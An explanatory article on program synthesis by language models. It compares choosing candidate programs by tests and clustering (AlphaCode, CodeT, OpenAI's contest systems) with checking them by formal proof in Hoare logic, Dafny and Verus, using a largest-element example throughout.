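# Program synthesis with language models: selecting code by tests and by formal proof

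## Programs written by language models and the question of correctness

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a computer program from a description of what the program should do. A compiler also produces a program, but its input already specifies every step of the computation. A synthesizer starts from a less detailed description and usually has to search among possible programs for one that fits the description (Gulwani, Polozov and Singh, *Program Synthesis*, 2017).

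Since 2021, the synthesizer has often been a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, including source code. Such a model can write a plausible program for almost any request, but it will probably write a different one if given the same request again. A synthesis system therefore needs a way to decide which programs to trust. Some systems run the programs on test inputs and choose from those that behave well. Others require a formal proof that the program does what it should, and separate software checks that proof.

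Testing programs is an older practice than proving them correct, and it takes less work. But Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) stress in *A benchmark for vericoding* that testing can show that a bug exists but typically cannot show that there are none, because there are too many inputs to try. They cite Shellshock, a security hole in the Bash shell that went undiscovered for 25 years. They also cite a Google report that over 30% of the company's software already came from natural-language requests to a model.

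### Three ways to describe a task

Most people describe a task to a language model in ordinary words, which is easy but often vague. Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) tested Google language models in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*. They collected 974 short Python tasks from crowdworkers, and some were ambiguous even to a careful reader, such as counting "the number of squares in a rectangle". They then edited some tasks by hand to clarify wording and fix faulty tests. On 100 tasks that existed in both versions, their largest model solved 63% before the editing and 79% after.

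Input/output examples are more concrete. The user supplies an input and the expected output, and the synthesizer looks for a program that matches them, but too many programs do. Gulwani and colleagues describe a spreadsheet user who wants "John Smith" turned into "Smith, J." Millions of programs may fit that one pair, most of which would fail on other names. *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), a review of synthesis methods, therefore treats a program inferred from examples as a hypothesis. In an extreme case, Austin and colleagues asked a model for a function that recognises Woodall numbers (1, 7, 23, 63, 159, 383 and so on) and gave it three examples, of which only 383 was a Woodall number. The model wrote a function that returned "true" for 383 and "false" for everything else.

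An example can also serve as a test. A test consists of a concrete input and a check on the output, usually a comparison with the expected answer. It runs the program on that input, so it directly checks the program's behavior on that input only.

A formal specification is a logical statement about all inputs. Manna and Waldinger (1978), in *A Deductive Approach to Program Synthesis*, split it into two conditions. The precondition (they wrote "input condition") lists what the program may assume about its input. The postcondition states how the result must relate to the input. Their specification for an integer square root has the precondition that n is an integer and n ≥ 0, and the postcondition that the result z is an integer with z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². It does not include a method for finding z. In general, a program f meets a specification with precondition P and postcondition R if, for every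 input a such that P(a) holds, f returns a result z such that R(a, z) holds.

A complete specification removes the guessing about what the program must do on an unseen input. But Gulwani and colleagues note that such a specification often seems to users as hard to write as the program.

### From theorem proving to language models

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed a version of the synthesis problem for circuits. By 1969 researchers were using automatic theorem provers to derive programs from specifications. In Manna and Waldinger's formulation, the prover must show that for every input a satisfying P(a), some output z satisfies R(a, z). If the proof is constructive, it contains a way of finding z, and one can extract a program from it. The early provers handled mathematical induction badly, so the systems struggled to produce programs with loops or recursion, which correspond to induction.

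Manna and Waldinger's 1977 report *Synthesis* presents DEDALUS, a system that used over a hundred rules to rewrite a specification step by step until only executable code in a LISP-like language remained. Researchers call this approach deductive synthesis. Its programs are correct by construction, provided the specification is right. But the tree of possible deductions grows exponentially, and nobody could guarantee that the search would end.

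Example-based, or inductive, synthesis developed in the 1970s with systems that learned small LISP programs from one or several input/output pairs. Later tools narrowed the search by asking the programmer for a partial program with holes, as Sketch does, or by using a small purpose-built language, as FlashFill does for string transformations in Microsoft Excel. They had to narrow it because the number of possible programs can be far too large to search. Gulwani and colleagues report that one of the best search methods of 2017 could explore a space of 10^79 programs, while finding an expert implementation of MD5, a standard hash function, would have required exploring a space of 10^5943.

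With language models, a synthesizer could take a description in English and write code in a general-purpose language. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters trained on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub. Austin and colleagues published their experiments with models of up to 137 billion parameters the same summer. Both groups gave their models a short description, often with a few examples, and got back ordinary Python. They didn't need a formal specification or a special-purpose language, but they had no guarantee that the programs were correct.

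### One prompt, many programs

A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a word, part of a word or a symbol. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Each step depends on the text so far, so one different draw near the beginning can lead to a quite different program. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are, with low values concentrating probability on the most likely tokens and high values spreading it out. Each finished program is called a sample, or candidate.

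Spread is useful when there is a way of checking. For one mid-sized Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 worked best with a single try and 0.8 with a hundred, because with many tries only one of them has to be right. They measured success by pass@k, the share of tasks for which at least one of k samples is correct, with "correct" meaning that the sample passes the task's tests. To estimate it for one task they drew n samples, counted the c correct ones, and computed

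pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all wrong. Averaging over tasks gives the score. On HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred.

Incorrect samples usually look right because training pushes the model towards code that resembles its training data. Resemblance is a poor guide to behaviour. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* that changing a single character can completely change what a program does without making it crash. Among the failed samples from Austin and colleagues' largest model, over 63% had no syntax error and ran to the end but gave wrong answers.

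Some of these errors occurred because the model solved a more familiar problem than the one it was given. Asked for the largest number that can be formed from a list of digits, the model returned the largest digit, which is the answer to a much more common exercise. Codex had trouble keeping track of which operation applied to which variable. When prompted to add 3 to y, subtract 4 from both x and w, and return the product of all four numbers, it left w unchanged and returned the product of only two. On another of Austin and colleagues' tasks, removing the first and last occurrence of a character from a string, every sample they inspected removed all the occurrences. Those samples all passed the task's three tests because no test string contained the character more than twice.

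These models date from 2021, and exercises of this size no longer measure what the best models can do. The difficulty of choosing among samples does not depend on the size of the exercise, though, and Chen and colleagues measured it. When they generated a hundred samples per problem with an improved version of Codex, at least one sample passed the tests on 77.5% of the problems. When they chose the sample with the highest average log-probability per token, it passed on 44.5%. On about a third of the problems, then, the model generated a passing program, but choosing by the model's own confidence did not select one.

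### The running example

One small task will serve throughout. In words: return the largest element of a non-empty array of integers. As an example: for [3, 7, 2], return 7. As a specification, for an array a of length n and a result r:

- Precondition: n ≥ 1.
- Postcondition, first clause: r ≥ a[i] for every index i from 0 to n − 1.
- Postcondition, second clause: r = a[i] for at least one index i from 0 to n − 1.

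Manna and Waldinger used practically the same specification in 1977, for a program they called *maxlist*. Both clauses are necessary, the first requiring r to be at least as large as every element and the second requiring it to equal one of them. Returning a[0] satisfies the second clause but usually violates the first, while returning the sum of the elements' absolute values satisfies the first but usually violates the second. Together the clauses allow exactly one answer, because if r and s both satisfy them, then r ≥ s since s is an element, and s ≥ r since r is an element. The precondition that the array is nonempty is also necessary, because no program could satisfy the second clause on an empty array.

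Here is a correct candidate, in Python:

```python
def largest(a):
    m = a[0]
    for x in a:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

And here is a wrong one:

```python
def largest(a):
    m = 0
    for x in a:
        if x > m:
            m = x
    return m
```

The two programs differ only in the starting value of m. Starting from 0 is natural because it is right for a running total and harmless when the numbers are prices or ages. The second program fails exactly when every element is negative. On [−5, −2, −9] it returns 0 instead of −2. This result satisfies the first clause, since 0 is at least as large as every element, but violates the second, since 0 is not in the array.

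### Two pipelines

AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests, is the standard example of selection by tests. It uses a language model to generate a very large number of candidate programs from the problem description. It then filters them by running each one on the example tests in the description and discarding those that fail. A second model writes more test inputs, without the correct outputs. The system runs the remaining candidates on these inputs and clusters them by grouping those that give the same outputs. It submits one program from each group, starting with the largest group, until it reaches the submission limit. In the running example, both candidates pass the test on [3, 7, 2]. They would give different outputs on an extra input such as [−5, −2, −9], so they would fall into different groups, and the group sizes would determine which one the system submits first.

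Bursuc and colleagues describe a simple version of the proof-based pipeline. The system gives a formal specification to a language model, which writes a program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The system scans the output for known ways to bypass the check, such as the Lean keyword `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof. It then passes the file to a prover, which may be a program verifier such as Dafny or Verus or a proof assistant such as Lean. If the prover accepts the file, the system returns the program. Otherwise, it sends the error messages back to the model, which revises the program, the proof or both, and the cycle repeats up to a fixed number of times. Bursuc and colleagues call this task vericoding; it is also called verified program synthesis. The candidate that starts from 0 has no valid proof, because the second clause is false for [−5, −2, −9]. The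 candidate that starts from a[0] has one, but the model still has to write it in a form that the prover accepts. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), a post by a researcher in compiler verification, argues that with such a check the user need not trust the model at all. The user must still trust the specification and the software that checks the proof.

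## How AlphaCode samples, filters and clusters programs

DeepMind built AlphaCode for programming contests like those on Codeforces, where contestants typically have about three hours to solve five to ten problems. Each problem has a description several paragraphs long and one or more example tests. A server runs every submitted program on a larger set of hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all. Wrong submissions carry a penalty. To imitate these conditions, Li and colleagues limited AlphaCode to ten submissions per problem, however many programs it generated.

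AlphaCode dates from 2022, and its scores are far below what the best systems reach now. Later systems kept much of its method, though.

### Sampling

The AlphaCode models have between 300 million and 41 billion parameters. Li and colleagues trained them first on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub and then on CodeContests, a dataset they compiled from past contests. Its training set has 13,328 problems with correct and incorrect human submissions. In the second stage, a few lines added above each problem description labelled the submission as correct or incorrect and gave the problem's difficulty rating and tags for the kind of algorithm, such as "greedy" or "dp" (dynamic programming). When the model generates programs for a new problem, the label is always "correct".

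AlphaCode draws up to a million samples per problem at a relatively high temperature, prompting for half in Python and half in C++. It also fills in the tags and rating at random, choosing tags from the 50 most common and a rating between 800 and 3500. It could not use the real tags because contestants cannot see them during a contest. The random tags probably lead the model to try different approaches to the same problem.

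### Filtering and clustering

Next, the system runs every sample on the example tests and discards those that fail. On average, 0.73% of samples from the 41-billion-parameter model passed. At that rate, a million samples leave about 7,300 programs from which to choose ten submissions, although the number varied greatly between problems. On about 8% of the problems, none of the million samples passed.

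Example tests are a weak filter because there are few of them, an average of 1.5 per problem in the validation set. In the running example, suppose the tests are [3, 7, 2] with answer 7 and [5, 1] with answer 5. The candidate that starts from a[0] and the candidate that starts from 0 both pass. Adding more tests with positive numbers would not help, because the two programs agree on every array with at least one non-negative element.

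Many of the programs left after filtering are the same algorithm written differently, so submitting several of them would waste attempts. To detect these duplicates, AlphaCode clusters the programs by their outputs on additional inputs. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to generate these inputs from a problem description, using existing test inputs as training data.

If this model generates the input [−4, −2], the candidate that starts from a[0] returns −2 and the one that starts from 0 returns 0, so the system puts them in different clusters. A program that sorts the array and returns the last element joins the −2 cluster. The system can count how many programs returned −2 but can't determine whether −2 is the right answer.

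If there are fewer than ten clusters, the system submits one program from each, then returns to the largest and picks programs it has not yet submitted.

Some generated inputs break the rules of the problem, but Li and colleagues note that even these can help group programs. On an empty array, for instance, the program that starts from a[0] crashes, while the one that starts from 0 returns 0. An invalid input can also separate correct programs. A version that starts from minus infinity is correct on every non-empty array, but on the empty one it returns minus infinity instead of crashing, so it would end up in a different cluster from the program that starts from a[0].

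### Why the largest cluster is often correct

Li and colleagues found that taking the clusters from largest to smallest worked best. They suggest that correct programs tend to behave alike, while incorrect ones can fail in many ways. If a problem has exactly one right output for each valid input, correct programs must give the same outputs on all valid inputs. Suppose 10% of the surviving programs are correct and the other 90% are spread evenly over 50 mistakes. Each mistake then accounts for 1.8% of the programs, so the correct cluster is the largest.

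The largest cluster can be wrong when many samples share one mistake. If a model usually starts its running maximum from 0, then on a list whose maximum is −2, more programs will output 0 than −2. AlphaCode would still solve the problem on its second submission, but a user who wanted a single program would get the wrong one. When a problem accepts several outputs, such as any shortest path through a maze, correct programs may be spread over many clusters. A cluster can also contain both correct and incorrect programs if the generated inputs don't reveal the difference between them.

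On hard problems, correct programs may be too rare to form a large cluster. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, measured this on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest with six 100-point problems. Each problem is divided into subtasks, and a contestant may submit 50 programs per problem. The researchers generated 5,000 programs per subtask with gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Submitting programs at random scored 300.10 points out of 600, and submitting from the largest clusters first scored 299.87.

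They then ranked the same clusters by having the language model compare one program from each of two clusters and pick the better one. Each cluster went through ten comparisons, and those with the most wins ranked first. This scored 446.75, enough for a gold medal. So the clusters were useful on these problems even though their size was not. The comparisons used about 7.3 billion tokens, as many as generating the programs did.

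### Measuring generation and selection

The score pass@k leaves selection out, because one correct sample among the k is enough. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle that knows the tests and picks the best sample. Their estimate for one task, with c correct programs among n samples, is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it gives the right value on average. The fraction in the formula is the share of k-element subsets of the n samples that contain only wrong programs. If each sample is independently correct with probability p, each subset contains only wrong programs with probability (1 − p)^k. The expected share is therefore also (1 − p)^k, which is the probability that k new samples are all wrong.

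Replacing p with the observed success rate c/n in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a value on average when k is greater than 1. With n = 4, c = 1 and k = 2, three of the six possible pairs contain the correct sample, so the unbiased estimate is 0.5. The formula with c/n gives 1 − 0.75² ≈ 0.44, because it also counts pairs in which the same wrong sample appears twice.

Li and colleagues introduced the metric n@k to account for how well a system selects among its samples. The system generates k samples and submits n of them, chosen using only the information a contestant would have. It solves the problem if any of the n passes the hidden tests. Pass@k is the case where all k samples are submitted, so it is an upper limit for n@k. AlphaCode's main score is 10@k. For someone who needs a single program, 1@k would be more relevant, since no contest server will reject the wrong attempts.

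### AlphaCode's results

Li and colleagues tested AlphaCode on 117 validation problems, all published after its training data. The table gives the percentage solved with ten submissions.

| Model | 1,000 samples | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 16.9 | 22.6 | 27.1 | 30.1 |
| 41 billion parameters | 16.9 | 23.9 | 28.2 | 31.8 |
| 41 billion, with clustering | 21.0 | 26.2 | 31.8 | 34.2 |

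All three rows include filtering on the example tests. At a million samples, clustering added 2.4 percentage points, or about three of the 117 problems. On a separate test set of 165 problems, clustering raised the score at 100,000 samples from 27.7% to 29.6%.

The evidence for clustering is stronger with the 1-billion-parameter model, which Li and colleagues trained at least three times in each setting. At a million samples, clustering raised its score from 24.2% to 28.4%, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. At 1,000 samples, clustering made no clear difference (12.4% without, 12.2% with). On average, only about six in 1,000 of this model's programs passed the example tests, so there were often few programs to choose from. That doesn't fully explain the result, because the 41-billion-parameter model gained 4.1 points from clustering at 1,000 samples.

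In the same experiments, training the model to distinguish correct submissions from incorrect ones raised the score at 1,000 samples from 6.8% to 10.6%. Adding the tags and ratings raised the score at a million samples only from 21.9% to 22.4%, well within the margin of error.

The solve rate kept rising with more samples, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of their number, so each equal gain required multiplying the number of samples again. For the 41-billion-parameter model without clustering, each tenfold increase added less than the one before: 7.0, 4.3 and then 3.6 points. Li and colleagues found that pass@k did not flatten in this way. Even with filtering and clustering, 10@k remained far below pass@k, so AlphaCode had written correct programs for many problems on which it submitted only wrong ones. Samadi and colleagues saw a similar gap grow on IOI 2025 as they generated more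 programs. Without any filtering, extra samples did not help, since ten programs picked at random from a million are no better than ten picked from a thousand.

The tests in CodeContests accept some wrong or slow programs, so Li and colleagues also submitted AlphaCode's programs to Codeforces. They simulated taking part in ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants. On average AlphaCode ranked in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median, and its results ranged from the top 20.9% to the top 73.9%. It needed an average of 2.4 submissions for each problem it solved. Without the limit of ten submissions, AlphaCode's average rank improved to the top 48.8%, but it used an average of 28.8 submissions per solved problem.

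### Learned scores and generated tests

AlphaCode picks any program from a cluster, although programs that agree on the generated inputs may still differ on the hidden tests or in speed. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successor that uses a trained model for this choice. The new system, based on the general-purpose language model Gemini Pro, also generated up to a million samples per problem, but only in C++ because the developers had found that C++ samples were of higher quality than Python ones. Filtering removed about 95% of the samples and left an average of 50,000 per problem. The system kept the ten largest clusters, and a second version of Gemini Pro scored each program in them from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be correct. The system submitted the highest-scoring program from each cluster.

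AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of 77 Codeforces problems, compared with 25% for the original AlphaCode, and its developers estimated that it did better than 85% of contestants. It needed only about 100 samples per problem to match the original's performance with a million. The base model, training data and selection method had all changed, and the report gives no separate figure for the scoring model's contribution. But if 100 samples were enough to match the old system, most of the improvement probably came from generating better programs.

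CodeT, a method from Microsoft (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), has the language model write complete tests, including the expected outputs. It runs every program on every generated test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. Some of the generated tests are wrong, so a program that fails one may still be correct. CodeT therefore scores each group by the agreement between programs and tests, multiplying the number of programs in the group by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, where the task is to square a number, two programs that pass the same three tests score 2 × 3 = 6 and rank above a single program that passes four tests and scores 4.

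In the running example, suppose that 45 of 100 candidates start from a[0] and 55 start from 0, and that the model writes ten tests with correct answers, two of which contain only negative numbers. The correct group scores 45 × 10 = 450 and the incorrect group scores 55 × 8 = 440, so CodeT returns a correct program, while ranking by cluster size would return an incorrect one. If the split is 40 to 60, the scores are 400 and 480, and both methods return an incorrect program.

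Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared CodeT with their own version of AlphaCode's clustering. On HumanEval, the strongest Codex model solved 47.0% of the problems with one random sample, 55.1% with clustering and 65.8% with CodeT. When only one program was allowed per problem, CodeT did better than clustering for all five models they tried, on both HumanEval and a set of Austin and colleagues' Python tasks. They write that clustering was "consistently inferior", but when ten programs were allowed, it did better than CodeT in three of the ten comparisons.

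CodeT assumes that wrong programs rarely agree with each other by chance. But the same model writes both the programs and the tests, so both may contain the same misreading of the task. One HumanEval task is to sort an array in a direction that depends on the sum of its first and last values. Four programs summed the whole array instead and passed 138 of the generated tests, for a score of 4 × 138 = 552. Three programs that correctly summed only the first and last values passed 158 tests, but scored only 3 × 158 = 474. On 53 of the 164 problems, the weakest Codex model generated a correct program, but CodeT did not place it in the top group. The researchers attributed about 80% of these cases to the model's failure to understand the description. On the much harder CodeContests problems, CodeT raised the share solved with a single submission from 0.7% to only 2.1%.

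Researchers still use the method. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) uses it as a baseline, and *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) applies the same agreement check to decide which generated tests to keep.

### Reasoning models and hand-built selection

In 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, and it can run code while it works. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1 with two later systems. One is o1-ioi, which had more training on programming problems and a selection procedure much like AlphaCode's. The other is o3, a more heavily trained model without such a procedure.

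For the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask. The model also wrote separate programs to generate random inputs and to check that they were valid. The system kept 256 inputs per subtask and clustered the candidates by their outputs on those inputs. It then ranked the clusters using a learned quality score and penalties for errors on the generated inputs, for failing the public tests and for earlier submissions from the same cluster. OpenAI tuned the ranking weights by simulating previous years' contests.

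o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600 in the live contest, which put it in the 49th percentile. Fifty random submissions per problem would have scored 156 on average, and submitting all 10,000 would have scored 362.14, just above the gold-medal threshold. So o1-ioi had written programs good enough for a gold medal, but its selection procedure gained only 57 of the 206 points between random choice and submitting everything. On Codeforces, where ratings work much like those in chess, o1-ioi had a rating of 1807 without selection. Discarding programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and the full procedure raised it to 2214, so more than two thirds of the gain came from filtering on the public tests.

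Without clustering, o3 reached a Codeforces rating of 2724 and scored 395.64 on the 2024 IOI problems. OpenAI generated 1,024 programs per problem and submitted the 50 on which o3 had used the most computation. o3 often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, and compared the outputs of the two on small random inputs. For the largest-element task, the simple program might sort the array and return its last element. A few random arrays of negative numbers would then expose a candidate that starts its running maximum at 0. o3 could correct this mistake before submission without needing a person to supply expected outputs.

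The paper concludes that such habits, which the model developed in training, "eliminated the need" for hand-engineered clustering. The results only partly support this. They show that o3 could win a gold medal without clustering, but the paper reports no run with clustering, which might have scored higher. OpenAI also ran o3 on the IOI problems after the contest, whereas o1-ioi competed live.

### Contest programming in 2025 and 2026

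In September 2025, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said that the system chose which solutions to submit without any special selection software. Its first submission was correct on 11 problems, and it solved the hardest problem on its ninth submission. Google's Gemini also reached gold-medal level, and according to Google DeepMind (2025) it solved a problem that no university team solved.

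In July 2026, an OpenAI system competed against 12 of the world's best programmers at the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Tokyo. *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that the system solved all five problems in the algorithm division, including two that none of the humans solved. It scored 8,300 points, and the best human scored 4,300. In *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (The Decoder), an OpenAI researcher describes the system as a model with a "small harness" for using more computation.

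AlphaCode's approach is still in use. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran et al., 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that attempted the IOI 2026 problems during the contest as an unofficial entrant. It scored 535.4 out of 600, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The system kept to the human time and submission limits, but it used up to 760 GPUs.

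This system works in five rounds. In each of the first four, it generates 200 programs per problem, groups them by similarity and submits one from each of ten groups. The contest server returns a score for every subtask, and the model is given these scores and some of the earlier programs when it writes the next 200. In the last round, the system generates 1,000 programs, runs them on test inputs and submits the ten ranked highest by a scoring script. The model writes both the inputs and the script.

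Ficek and colleagues measured how much the rounds help by running a general version of the system on the IOI 2025 problems. The average score rose from 343.9 after one round to 502.0 after five. On the ICPC 2025 problems, where the server reports only pass or fail, the number solved rose only from 9.0 to 9.6 out of 12. They suggest that pass-or-fail verdicts give the model less information than subtask scores. Outside a contest, there is usually no server that runs hidden tests and returns either kind of result.

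## How a prover checks a program against a specification

A prover can check a program without running it. It derives logical formulas from the program's text and then has to prove them. If all the formulas are true, the program meets its specification on every input. Computer scientists developed the method for deriving these formulas in the late 1960s and the 1970s, and program verifiers still use essentially the same one.

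### Hoare triples

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, built his method on statements that programmers now call Hoare triples and write as {P} C {Q}. C is a piece of code, and P and Q are conditions on its variables. The triple means that if P is true when C starts, and C finishes, then Q is true at the end. For example, {x = 2} x := x + 1 {x = 3} is true, where ":=" stands for assignment. When C is a whole program, P and Q are the precondition and postcondition of its specification.

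Each kind of statement has its own rule for deriving triples. In the rules below, Q[x → E] means the condition Q with every x replaced by the expression E.

- Assignment: {Q[x → E]} x := E {Q} is always true.
- Sequence: if {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q}, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}.
- Branching: if {P and B} C₁ {Q} and {P and not B} C₂ {Q}, then {P} if B then C₁ else C₂ {Q}.
- Loop: if {I and B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

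The assignment rule works backwards, from the postcondition to the precondition. For x ≤ 5 to hold after x := x + 1, x + 1 ≤ 5 must hold before it, which means x ≤ 4. Working forwards easily leads to mistakes, such as concluding that x = x + 1 holds after x := x + 1, when no number satisfies that equation.

In the loop rule, I is the loop invariant, a statement that is true before and after every pass through the loop. If one pass preserves I, then any number of passes does too, so I is still true when the loop ends. The loop ends only when its test B is false, so at that point "I and not B" holds.

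Hoare tried his rules on a program that divides one number by another by repeated subtraction. The program has four assignments and one loop, and its formal proof took 12 lines, which he called "excessively tedious". According to *Fifty years of Hoare's Logic* (2019), he soon extended the logic to local variables and recursive procedures, but the tedium was a serious obstacle for larger programs.

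### Weakest preconditions

Much of that work is mechanical. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, defined wp(C, Q), the weakest precondition of the code C for the postcondition Q. It is the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which C is guaranteed to finish with Q true. To prove that C meets a specification with precondition P and postcondition Q, it is enough to calculate wp(C, Q) and show that P implies it. For code without loops, three rules do the calculation:

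- wp(x := E, Q) = Q[x → E]
- wp(C₁; C₂, Q) = wp(C₁, wp(C₂, Q))
- wp(if B then C₁ else C₂, Q) = (B implies wp(C₁, Q)) and (not B implies wp(C₂, Q))

One of Dijkstra's examples is a two-number version of the running example. The program must set m to the larger of x and y, so the postcondition is (m = x or m = y) and m ≥ x and m ≥ y. To check the assignment m := x, we replace m with x in the postcondition. This gives (x = x or x = y) and x ≥ x and x ≥ y, which simplifies to x ≥ y. The assignment is therefore correct exactly when x ≥ y, and by the same calculation m := y is correct exactly when y ≥ x. Dijkstra used these two results as the conditions of an if-statement, so the calculation produced both the program and its proof.

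This doesn't work for loops. Dijkstra's definition for a loop requires that, for some number k, the loop finishes within k passes with Q true. Since k can be any number, software can't simply write the condition out and simplify it. Instead, the programmer supplies an invariant. Dijkstra remarked that writing a loop seemed to require "the invention" of one, whereas branching had become fairly routine. *A Genetically Modified Hoare Logic* (2015) explains that once the programmer has supplied the invariants, working backwards through the program takes only simple substitutions. This produces a set of formulas, called verification conditions, in first-order logic, the ordinary logic of "and", "not", "for every" and "there is".

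### The largest element, worked through

The Python loop in the running example moves through the array without naming an index. The proof needs one, so here is the correct candidate with the index i written out:

```
m := a[0]
i := 0
while i < n:
    if a[i] > m:
        m := a[i]
    i := i + 1
```

At the start of each pass, the program has examined the elements before position i, and m is at least as large as all of them. A suitable invariant has three clauses:

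- Range: 0 ≤ i ≤ n.
- Bound: m ≥ a[j] for every j from 0 to i − 1.
- Membership: m = a[k] for at least one k from 0 to n − 1.

The invariant must satisfy three verification conditions: it is true on entry to the loop, each pass preserves it, and it implies the postcondition at exit.

**Entry.** The precondition n ≥ 1 must imply the invariant with 0 in place of i and a[0] in place of m. The range clause becomes 0 ≤ 0 ≤ n, which is true. The bound clause is true because there are no positions before 0. The membership clause requires a[0] to be an element of the array, which is true because n ≥ 1.

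**Preservation.** Suppose the invariant holds and i < n. The loop body ends with i := i + 1, so the invariant must hold with i + 1 in place of i after the if-statement. The branching rule then gives two cases.

If a[i] > m, the program sets m to a[i]. The new m is larger than the old one, which was at least as large as every earlier element, so the bound clause holds up to position i. The membership clause holds with k = i. If a[i] ≤ m, m stays the same. It is at least as large as a[i] and every earlier element, and it is still an element of the array, so both clauses still hold. In both cases, i + 1 ≤ n because i < n.

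**Exit.** Suppose the invariant holds and the loop test is false, so i ≥ n. The range clause gives i ≤ n, so i = n. The bound clause then covers the whole array, as the postcondition's first clause requires, and the membership clause is the postcondition's second clause. The proof needs the range clause, even though it may look obvious, because i ≥ n alone does not imply i = n.

For the candidate that starts from 0, only the entry condition changes. Its membership clause now requires that if n ≥ 1, then 0 = a[k] for some k. This is false for [−5, −2, −9], so the proof fails. It is also false for [3, 7, 2], where the program returns the right answer, so a counterexample to a verification condition is not always an input on which the program fails. It may only show that the invariant does not describe the program.

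A more accurate invariant for this candidate would replace the membership clause with "m = 0 or m = a[k] for at least one k". The entry and preservation conditions are then true, but the exit condition is false, because the invariant no longer guarantees that m is an element of the array. In any counterexample, m is 0 and every element is negative, and these are exactly the arrays on which the program returns the wrong answer. No other invariant can make all three conditions true, because the program would then be correct on [−5, −2, −9], where it actually returns 0.

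A correct program can also fail the check. If the correct candidate's invariant omits the membership clause, the exit condition fails. *Lectures 6 and 7*, a set of course notes on Hoare logic, warns that a failed proof can mean incorrect code, an incorrect specification or an unfinished proof.

### Termination

If the programmer forgets the line i := i + 1, the loop runs forever, yet all three verification conditions are still true. A Hoare triple covers only runs that finish, so a program that never finishes satisfies it trivially. The lecture slides *Hoare Logic, Part I* include the extreme case of an endless loop that does nothing, for which even the postcondition "false" is valid.

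Computer scientists call this partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to finish. To prove that a loop finishes, one can use a variant, an integer expression that is not negative when a pass begins and falls by at least 1 with every pass. In the running example, the variant is n − i, which starts at n, so the loop can make at most n passes. Without i := i + 1, the variant never falls, and the extra verification condition fails.

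Hoare also counted running out of memory, or exceeding the largest number the computer can store, as a failure to terminate. He thought it was probably better to leave these cases to the machine, which could give a warning. Among present-day verifiers, Dafny has standard integers with no upper limit, so i + 1 can't overflow, while Verus works with the fixed-width integers of real machines and requires a proof that i + 1 fits. In this program it does, because i < n and n itself fits.

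### Dafny and Verus

Dafny is a programming language designed for verification. Verus is a verifier for Rust, a language for operating systems and other low-level software. In both, the programmer writes the specification and the invariants next to the code. Here is the running example in Dafny:

```dafny
method Largest(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length >= 1
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < a.Length ==> m >= a[j]
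  ensures exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 0;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 0 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> m >= a[j]
    invariant exists k :: 0 <= k < a.Length && m == a[k]
    decreases a.Length - i
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

The `requires` and `ensures` lines are the specification. The `invariant` and `decreases` lines are the part of the proof that a person or a language model has to write. They have no effect when the program runs. Dafny generates the conditions for entry, preservation, exit and termination from this text, along with a condition for every array access that the index is within bounds.

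The verifier then passes the conditions to an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, usually Z3. The solver searches for values that make a formula true, using built-in methods for integers, arrays and similar data. To prove a condition, the verifier gives the solver the condition's negation. For the candidate that starts from 0, the negated entry condition is that n ≥ 1 and a[k] ≠ 0 for every k from 0 to n − 1. An array containing only 5 satisfies this, so the entry condition is false.

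There are three possible results. If the solver shows that no values satisfy the negation, it has proved the condition. If it finds such values, they are a counterexample that refutes the condition. Otherwise, it answers "unknown" or runs until the verifier stops it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ALGOVERI* that solvers cannot avoid this third result, because some formulas used in proofs belong to classes that no algorithm can decide.

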